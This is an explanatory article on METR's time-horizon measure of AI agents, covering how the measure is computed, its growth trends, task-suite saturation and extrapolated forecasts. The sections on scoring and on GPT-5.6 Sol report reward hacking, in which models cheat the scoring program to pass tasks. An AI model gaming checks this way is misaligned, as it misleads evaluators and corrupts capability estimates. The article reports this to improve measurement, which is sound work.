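# Forecasting what AI agents will do on their own from trends in task length

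## Measuring tasks by how long they take people

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person's help. Researchers now rate agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, meaning the time a skilled person needs for the same tasks. That length has grown exponentially for years, and forecasters extend the trend to estimate when agents will handle work that takes people a day, a month or a year. The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Most of its tasks are software tasks with results that a computer can check, and the main dispute about the forecasts is how well success on such tasks predicts success on ordinary work.

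In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran most models in a basic scaffold, a program that executes the model's commands. The model writes one command, the scaffold executes it, and the model reads the output, including any error message, before writing the next. This continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance. Other scaffolds do more; one has the model propose six commands and score each, then runs the highest-scoring one. The choice of scaffold matters because results depend on both the model and the scaffold. Kwa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 a different scaffold from the rest after seeing it struggle to use tools and respond to feedback in the basic one.

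Developers usually report a model's ability as the percentage of problems it solves in a fixed test, called a benchmark. An employer can learn very little from a score of 70% about which jobs an agent could take over. Kwa and colleagues point out that many benchmarks consist of artificial problems that nobody would pay to have solved. Some benchmarks, such as HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, also filtered their problems against the best models of the day, so a low score partly reflects how the problems were chosen. Benchmarks also saturate, which means that the best models solve nearly everything and their scores no longer distinguish them. Researchers then move to a harder test, whose percentages have no fixed relation to the old ones. No single conventional benchmark gives a useful comparison between GPT-2, from 2019, and a model from 2025.

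Human working time puts different kinds of tasks on a common scale. In METR's original task suite (the fixed set of tasks behind its estimates), picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person about 3 seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, when the programmer has to infer the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Near the top of the range, making a financial testing program run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor takes eight hours. Much of the measure's appeal is that anyone who has worked in an office has some feeling for the difference between a one-minute job and a one-day job.

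Agents fail some short tasks and complete some longer ones, so the measure has to involve a probability. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. Its 80% time horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. METR estimates these horizons by timing skilled people on the tasks, running the agent on the same tasks and fitting a curve that relates the agent's success to the time people took.

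METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR ran it repeatedly on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% is therefore an average over very different tasks. Someone who gives GPT-5 a two-hour task is mostly uncertain about which of these groups it falls into, and running the agent again will help only if it is in the mixed group.

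### Common misreadings

METR (2026), in a list of the method's limitations, describes the horizon as an amount of consecutive human labour that an agent can replace half the time. The "2 hours 17 minutes" is therefore how long the work takes a person. METR has corrected misunderstandings of the horizon more than once, and the most common is to take it for the time an agent can work on its own. Running all night does not show that an agent has an eight-hour horizon. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they produce code faster and partly because they take fewer actions. They look up less and often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial.

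The horizon is also not the longest task an agent can do. *METR Time Horizons*, a page where the research group Epoch AI republishes the figures, uses that phrase but explains the method correctly a few lines later. GPT-5 failed consistently on many tasks shorter than its horizon, while OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, completed several tasks that take people more than four hours.

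A two-hour horizon applies to the kinds of tasks METR uses, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and not to all two-hour work. Horizons in other fields can be longer or shorter by orders of magnitude. For making coffee in the physical world, for example, METR puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, at only about 2 minutes. Even within software, a task's length depends on who is timed. METR times skilled professionals who come to a task with little background, much as a new hire or a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues took real problems from one of METR's own code repositories, an outside contractor needed 81 minutes for a repair that a maintainer of the code had made in 5. Across the four problems with times for both groups, maintainers were roughly 5 to 18 times faster. If that ratio held generally, GPT-5's horizon would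 amount to between 8 and 27 minutes of an insider's work. Four problems are too few to establish a ratio, but a company that measures tasks by its own employees' time will clearly get shorter horizons than METR does.

Many small tasks also do not add up to a long one. METR, for example, counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words for one fact is similar, because many people, or many copies of a model, could divide either job and work in parallel. The long tasks that interest METR are hard to divide this way. When a programmer debugs a complicated system, each repair exposes a new fault, which makes sense only to somebody who remembers what has already been tried.

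Finally, people cannot safely hand over every task shorter than an agent's horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are damaging and hard to detect. Doubling the horizon also does not halve the human work. METR expects that an agent that needs help half as often will tend to fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

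### From Ngo's proposal to METR's paper

The idea of rating AI by human time is older than the measurements. Researchers working on AI forecasts had discussed similar concepts by 2020, but METR credits Richard Ngo's proposal. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) objected to treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, as a line that AI either has or has not crossed, and suggested a scale instead. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t for the task. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognising objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at exams, short articles and most of the individual tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing a patient. A one-day AGI would have to do so at negotiating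 business deals and developing new apps, a one-month AGI at founding startups and making scientific discoveries, and a one-year AGI at basically everything, since people can almost always break up longer projects into parts.

Ngo's proposal compared what an AI can do in any amount of time with what a person can do in a fixed amount. METR's measure also limits only the human's time, which is one reason it is so easily confused with running time.

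Ngo tentatively gave three reasons why longer tasks should be harder for a machine. Staying coherent for a long time is hard, even for people. The longer a language model works on something, the further it moves from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can collect fewer examples. Ngo judged the systems of 2023 to be one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. Asked in the discussion below the post when AI would act coherently over several days, Ngo offered a "very haphazard" guess that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, which means doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, AI would reach this point in six or seven years.

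Two disagreements in that discussion still divide forecasters. One commenter expected the growth itself to speed up, because AI that can do longer tasks would help with AI research and because skill at fairly long tasks would generalise to much longer ones. Another doubted that length was the right thing to measure. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor may each take a person a month, but the inventor spends the month building up new concepts, and the commenter thought language models would need new algorithms for that. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but replied that it would learn to do them closer together than one would expect without the framework. Extrapolating from task length depends on something like this being true. If month-long tasks have little in common except their length, a forecast date for "one-month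 tasks" can't be used to predict when AI will do any particular one.

METR turned the idea into a measurement in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, obtained human times for most of them and tested models going back to GPT-2. They found that the longest horizon of any released model had had a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. To make the idea measurable, they made it much more modest. Ngo's one-hour AGI must beat most experts on most cognitive tasks, whereas an agent with a one-hour horizon has to reach a set standard about half the time on software and research tasks that take people an hour. Kwa and colleagues say that their forecast of a one-month horizon is not a forecast of one-month AGI.

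METR has continued its measurements and published its latest results in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure as models improve. The new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

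### Four steps from a measurement to a forecast

To turn test results into a claim about future work, a forecaster measures the horizons of successive models, fits a trend to them, extends the trend to a date, and translates the horizon reached by that date into real tasks. Kwa and colleagues took all four steps. They found that the horizon doubled every seven months and extended that trend to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, which it reaches around the end of the decade. They argued that this length would matter in practice, partly because new employees start to be useful after roughly a month, so an agent with such a horizon might be able to learn a job as an employee does. Each step can fail while the others hold, so it helps to consider them separately.

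Measurement can fail for a single model when the result depends on how cheating is scored. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it had cheated in some of its attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported that the horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures. If the same attempts counted as successes, it was above 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite.

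Yet inaccurate time horizons can still give an accurate trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount doesn't change how fast they grow. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler notes that this bias could affect the trend's slope and that the available data cannot rule it out.

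Even if every horizon is right, the trend can mislead, because fitting a constant doubling time treats every doubling as an equally large step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. So raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Several quick doublings may mean only that models were crossing an easy part of the scale.

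Extending the trend line assumes that the causes of past growth will continue, or that changes in them will cancel out. Kwa and colleagues thought that limits on computing power could slow the growth and that using AI to do AI research could speed it up. They were unsure whether the recent practice of training models specifically to act as agents would be a lasting source of progress or a one-time gain.

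Most of the present argument is about translation. At great lengths, it is unclear what a horizon would mean. METR says it cannot tell from its tasks whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the job with no feedback at all, because none of the tasks involves a back-and-forth with a human. At shorter lengths, there is already some evidence of a gap. Newsroom America reported that in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam converted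 the projections from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks, instead of using direct tests on METR's tasks, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

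## Timed benchmark tasks and the growth they show

### Timing people and running agents

Kwa and colleagues drew most of their original 170 tasks from two existing collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. The other 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), were new and are single steps in a programmer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds. METR needed them to measure models from before 2023, which were too weak for the longer tasks.

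Tasks change as they get longer. Those under a minute mostly test what a programmer knows. A ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real project, such as configuring a common software package. Tasks that somebody might pay for individually first appear at around an hour, and eight-hour tasks produce valuable pieces of software.

METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at the SWAA tasks and 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks.

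METR counts only successful attempts towards a task's length and takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale on which doublings matter, because someone who takes twice as long as usual balances someone who takes half as long.

Leaving out people's failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since those who would have needed the longest are the most likely to give up. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. But timing newcomers instead of insiders makes tasks look longer. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues had no human times and used researchers' estimates.

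METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. This takes roughly a thousand runs. (Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task.) The runs could in theory finish in a day, but software breaks or a task needs repair, so an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

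METR counts each run as a success or a failure. Many tasks have only those two outcomes, but others produce a score, and for these METR sets a success threshold based on human performance. In HCAST, the threshold is the target score that human testers were also trying to reach. In RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, by finding a way to satisfy the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches the runs for signs of it with language models, keyword searches and by hand. Several people then review the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. METR also checks that the model didn't fail merely because it ran out of its allowance.

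### Reading a horizon off the success curve

METR now has a length for every task and a set of successes and failures for the agent. It fits a logistic curve to them, which has the form:

log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(task length)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0, while an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.39. The number a sets the agent's general level, and b is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR estimates a and b separately for each agent.

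As an example, an agent might have a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, with length in minutes. These values are invented, but they describe an agent about as strong as OpenAI's o3. Its chance of success is 50% when 4.2 − 0.6 · log₂(length) is zero. At that point log₂(length) is 7, so the 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. At the 80% horizon the log-odds are 1.39, so log₂(length) is about 4.7 and the horizon is about 26 minutes. The same curve gives the agent a 77% chance of success on a 32-minute task and a 23% chance on a task of about eight and a half hours.

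The 80% horizon in this example is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. The ratio depends only on b. An agent with a = 2.1 and b = 0.3 would also have a 50% horizon of 128 minutes, but its success rate would fall so gradually with task length that its 80% horizon would be only about 5 minutes. Two agents with the same 50% horizon may therefore not be equally useful for work that has to be dependable.

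In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate. It could be used to calculate a 99% horizon, which would interest an employer more than the 50% one. In the example with b = 0.6, the 99% horizon would be 38 seconds. An estimate at that level therefore depends on the shortest tasks, and a single broken one could ruin it. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks this short, and it is hard to time people accurately on them.

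Before fitting the curve, Kwa and colleagues reduced the weight of tasks that belong to families of close variants, because a model that can do one variant can often do the others. They weighted each task by one divided by the square root of the size of its family, so four variants of a problem together count as much as two unrelated problems.

To estimate the uncertainty in a model's horizon, METR randomly draws families of tasks from the suite, then tasks within those families, then individual runs. It refits the curve to this sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The published interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It is wide for most models because tasks that take humans the same time vary greatly in how hard they are for AI, so a different selection of tasks could have given quite a different horizon.

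The curve is a simplification. Kwa and colleagues thought it fitted fairly well but noticed a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks and the shortest HCAST tasks, and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes also departs from it. METR also made a mistake in fitting the curve. METR says that until 3 March 2026 its program used a penalised regression, which adds a term that the method as described does not include. It has corrected the program, but the horizons it published in January 2026 predate the correction.

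### The trend in the first two suites

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, and o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. That is a roughly 3,300-fold increase, or between 11 and 12 doublings in about six years. The line through all the leading models gives a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240 days. Horizons measured at 80% success are much shorter but grow at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

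The interval for the doubling time is proportionally much narrower than the intervals for individual models' horizons, because an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon but hardly changes the slope of the trend.

The early part of the line depends heavily on SWAA, whose one-step tasks look very unlike the rest. Kwa and colleagues checked whether this mattered by removing SWAA and fitting a trend only to models from 2023 to 2025. That trend agreed with the one since 2019 when extended backwards. But they also found signs of faster growth at the end, as OpenAI's o3 was further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain.

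They also read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. Of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from November 2023, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. Only 2 of 32 failures by o1, a model from a year later, had this cause. The most common problem for o1 was giving up too early, which caused 16 failures. The two samples aren't directly comparable, because o1 succeeded at more tasks and its failures were on harder ones. But it makes sense that an agent that notices its mistakes and tries something else will do much better on long tasks, which have more chances to go wrong.

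In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original suite with one of 228 tasks. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53. It made most of the removals and revisions because tasks had confusing descriptions, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for the best models. The upper limit of the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

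However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 long tasks, and the other 26 times were estimated. If people generally underestimate how long such projects take, the horizons reported for the strongest models are too short.

The revision changed some horizon estimates considerably. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, an increase of 55%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell, one of them from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend line became steeper.

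METR also moved its tests at this time from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To measure the effect of the move, it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did somewhat better under Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. METR concluded that the new software accounted for only a small part of the changes, and that the new tasks, together with random variation between runs, accounted for more.

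The effect on the doubling time depends on where the line starts:

| Suite | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

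The doubling time of 196 days in the top row differs from the 207 days in the 2025 paper because METR had since added newer models. Time Horizon 1.1 also gives 196 days for the whole period, but this only weakly confirms the figure because the early part of both trend lines is identical. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and reused their old horizons.

The recent figures differ more, and the choice of tasks alone moved the doubling time since 2023 by about a month. METR had no rigid rule for choosing the added tasks, and thinks they probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so have a slightly different trend. The new figure of 131 days falls within the old figure's interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval describes how the figure might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

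In both suites, growth was faster after 2023 than over the whole period, though how much faster is less certain. The trend lines that start in 2024 cover less than two years and so few models that one or two unusual releases can change the slope.

### Saturation

Estimating the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time requires plenty of tasks that it mostly fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of such tasks. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

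*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks expected to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and 4 of them reliably. It never solved the other five, and the position of the curve's upper end depended on just those five tasks.

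The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The bottom of the interval is roughly where METR had placed Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, so the suite could show that it was the better model, but could hardly measure by how much.

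Small decisions also have large effects near the ceiling, which is why GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended so heavily on how METR scored its cheating. Rescoring the same number of runs in the middle of the scale would have changed the result much less, because many other tasks of similar length would have constrained the curve.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite. A trend fitted through those measurements relies on numbers that METR does not trust, although they are still reasonable evidence that a model's horizon is long.

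The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is very expensive. Suppose METR wanted three successful attempts at a task that takes a month, or about 160 hours. If people succeeded half the time, as they did on the original longer tasks, METR would need about six attempts. If failures took as long as successes, that single task would require 960 hours of skilled work, more than a third of what the whole original suite required.

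### The second-generation suite

The results Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 come from METR's second-generation suite (TH2), which has much longer and more open-ended tasks.

The trend has continued on these tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment.

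The week-long figure fits reasonably well with the older measurements. Going from 12 hours, the February estimate for Opus 4.6, to a 40-hour week takes about 1.7 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a little over six months, and METR's report came nine months after the February estimate. This check is rough because the Opus 4.6 estimate was so uncertain and the tasks are different. Still, horizons kept growing beyond the range the old suite could measure.

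It is harder to say whether growth has sped up, because the answer depends on which trend is used for comparison. News reports compared the doubling time of 3.6 months with four months for the original plot. But the main result of the 2025 paper was seven months, and four months is close to the trend since 2023 on Time Horizon 1.1. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days since 2023 but longer than the 89 days since 2024. These figures show only that recent horizons have grown about tenfold a year, roughly three times the yearly growth in the long-run trend.

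Longer tasks also make it less clear what the scale measures. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that the idea of a time horizon may start to break down at several weeks of work. Several people cannot sensibly share an hour of debugging. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognisable parts, but they affect each other so constantly that one person will probably finish it fastest. But a month-long software project may benefit from a written design and a list of separate jobs, and several people can work on it at once.

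If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an agent that reliably did 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Some copies of the agent would plan the work and others would carry out the parts. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from an unwritten understanding of the whole. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed this understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and patient, and they can keep far more careful records than a human team would.

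Cotra reports a colleague's suggestion that the calendar time a large team would need might be a better measure of a task's difficulty than one person's working time. The two measures would be nearly the same for an hour of debugging, but for a project that fifty people could share, the team's time would be much shorter. On this scale, the growth in horizons from a day to a month would look smaller.

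An agent's success depends on how precisely a task is specified as well as on how long it is. By March 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. Cotra thinks agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on such extremely well-specified work, at a time when METR's estimate for the best model was about 12 hours. METR's tasks are well specified compared with ordinary work, but less precisely than a compiler, where an agent can check almost every detail of the result. TH2 moves towards more open-ended tasks, so a change in its horizons may partly reflect the different mix of tasks.

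### Horizons inferred from other benchmarks

METR can't test every model. In spring 2026, its list of recent models without a measured time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Forecasters sometimes use other tests to estimate the horizon of such a model, or of one too capable for METR's task suite to measure.

Kwa and colleagues also applied METR's method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from large open-source projects, with estimates of how long an engineer would need to solve them. The horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

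Kwa and colleagues suspect that the time estimates explain part of the difference. The estimates are for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code, which may shorten the easy tasks more than the hard ones. Suppose an easy repair takes a newcomer 40 minutes but is labeled as taking 5, while a hard one takes four hours and is labeled correctly. When a model progresses from the easy repair to the hard one, its horizon has grown 6-fold, but by the labels it has grown 48-fold. An error that multiplied every length equally would not affect the measured growth rate, but this kind would inflate it.

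The other way is to convert a general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a benchmark can compare models only within a limited range, since a bad model and a much worse one both score 0%. Their statistical framework addresses this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. A model that has taken both an easy test and a hard one links the two, so the framework can compare an older model that took only the easy test with a newer one that took only the hard test.

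To turn a score into a horizon, a forecaster fits a line relating scores to the logarithm of the horizon, using models that have both. The line then predicts a new model's horizon from its score. This takes minutes instead of weeks, and it works for models METR has never tested.

The prediction includes every error in METR's horizons and adds others. Models with the same general score can differ in how well they do long software tasks. The line predicts the logarithm of the horizon, so a model that is one doubling off the line has a horizon half or twice as long as predicted. The score also depends on which benchmark results are available. Soon after a release, these may be mostly results the developer chose to publish, and an outstanding result on one difficult test can raise the estimate for a model that is not especially good at long tasks.

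The most serious difficulty arises above 16 hours, where the older suite offers no reliable horizons to fit a trend line to. Suppose a line based on horizons of up to 16 hours predicts 256 hours for a new model, four doublings further on. If the true slope beyond 16 hours is 20% lower, the model's horizon is about 147 hours, and if it is 20% higher, about 446. Both errors grow with every further doubling. The longer tasks in TH2 should help by giving forecasters measured horizons in a range where they have so far had to guess.

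Naam's comparison with figures from inside OpenAI and Google depends on such a conversion. An error in the slope like the one above would change a horizon by less than a factor of two, while the gap with OpenAI's internal horizon is 33-fold, or about five doublings. The conversion is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap unless the relation between the ECI and the horizon no longer holds at all at these lengths.

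## Extending the trend line to a date

If the horizon grows exponentially, a forecaster needs only a starting horizon and a doubling time. The horizon at a date t is:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^((t − t₀)/D)

Here H₀ is the horizon on the starting date t₀ and D is the doubling time, so the exponent is the number of doublings between the two dates. To find when the horizon will reach a target length, the forecaster turns the formula around:

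date = t₀ + D · log₂(target/H₀)

A forecast can start from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and take a working month of 167 hours as its target. The target is 13.9 times the starting horizon, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times (log₂ 13.9 ≈ 3.8). At the long-run pace of seven months per doubling, this takes almost 27 months, and the horizon reaches a working month in spring 2028. At 131 days per doubling, the pace since 2023 on Time Horizon 1.1, it gets there in June 2027. At 3.6 months per doubling, the latest reported pace, it gets there in spring 2027.

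According to Faisal, METR's newest results, from November, put GPT-6 Astra's task length at about 40 hours, or one working week. Starting from this measurement leaves fewer doublings to go, with 2.1 needed to reach a working month and 5.6 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Start | Target | Doublings | At 7 months each | At 131 days each | At 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | Working month | 3.8 | Spring 2028 | June 2027 | Spring 2027 |
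| 40 hours, November 2026 | Working month | 2.1 | February 2028 | August 2027 | July 2027 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | Working year | 5.6 | Early 2030 | November 2028 | July 2028 |

METR's trend lines use each model's release date. The lower two rows start from the results' publication date instead, so their dates are slightly late.

Starting from the newer measurement makes the slowest forecast for a working month about three months earlier and the fastest about three months later, because growth between the two measurements was faster than one doubling every seven months but slower than one every 3.6 months. The forecasts for a working month now span about seven months instead of thirteen, since the choice of pace matters less when fewer doublings remain. The forecasts for a working year still span more than a year and a half.

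### How errors change the date

An error in the starting horizon shifts the forecast date by the same amount whether the target horizon is a month or a year. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3, which equals log₂(2.3), or 1.2 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that shifts the date by about five months.

An error in the doubling time adds up over every doubling in the forecast. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month was then eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon had been half as long, the forecast date would have been only 0.6 years later. If the true doubling time had been twice as long, the date would have been 4.8 years later.

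For targets only a few doublings away, however, the starting point can matter more. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, a one-month horizon would arrive in November 2027 from the low end and July 2026 from the high end, 16 months apart. The November results suggest that the July 2026 date was wrong. METR (2026) gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. Starting from 12 hours, the date varies only from March to October 2027 across that interval.

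Someone who needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time has to wait longer. The 80% horizon has typically been about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 2.3 doublings shorter. If the two trends run parallel, as they did in the 2025 data, the higher standard adds about ten months at 131 days per doubling and moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon from August 2027 to June 2028. METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend but has not measured them.

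### METR's projection of month-long tasks

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) forecast that if the trend of the previous six years continued to the end of the decade, leading AI systems would be able to carry out month-long projects on their own. The full paper by Kwa and colleagues gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for a 167-hour horizon on software tasks. Its range for that date runs from mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction, but only to mid-2030 in the discussion. The range in the discussion matches the paper's statement that the 80% interval is about two years wide.

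To get a range, Kwa and colleagues randomly altered their data, refitted the trend and noted the date when the new line reached 167 hours. They did this 10,000 times for each of several sources of error. In some versions they resampled the tasks, runs or models, much as METR does to get the interval for a single horizon. They also multiplied each task's length by a random factor, based on how much people's times varied, and tried different settings for fitting the success curve. In nearly all the refitted trends, the doubling time was not much longer than eight months, which is why the range is narrow.

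The 80% interval covers only errors in fitting the line. Kwa and colleagues said most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real ones, which the interval leaves out. Their forecast applies if the results generalise to real-world software tasks, which they had reasons to doubt. Real work rarely comes with automatic scoring and often involves other people, limited resources, changing conditions and mistakes that cannot be undone. The researchers thought accurate forecasts might need new benchmarks with these features.

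"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" treats errors in the horizons themselves as less serious. It predicts that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, in less than a decade agents would be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which would shift the date by just under two years at seven months per doubling.

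### Which years to fit

The same paper also gives a much earlier forecast, which assumes that growth continues at the pace of 2024 and 2025. About half the probability for when agents reach a one-month horizon then falls in 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this forecast because the period included only seven leading models.

In early work, the researchers found that task length doubled about every six months for models released since 2023, but about every three months for models from 2024 alone. They decided that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust, so they extended the trend back to 2019.

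ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for much faster growth that year. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score, and this might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. Instead, growth was somewhat faster than before and contained no very large jumps.

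A long period includes more models and averages out one-time gains. It is better if the causes of progress keep changing while the overall pace stays roughly the same. A short period is better if something has changed for good, and the growth of reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI ability and found it in three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a test in which models had no outside tools, though it had little earlier data for comparison. The recent pace is therefore a more reasonable basis for forecasting software tasks that come with tests than for work in general.

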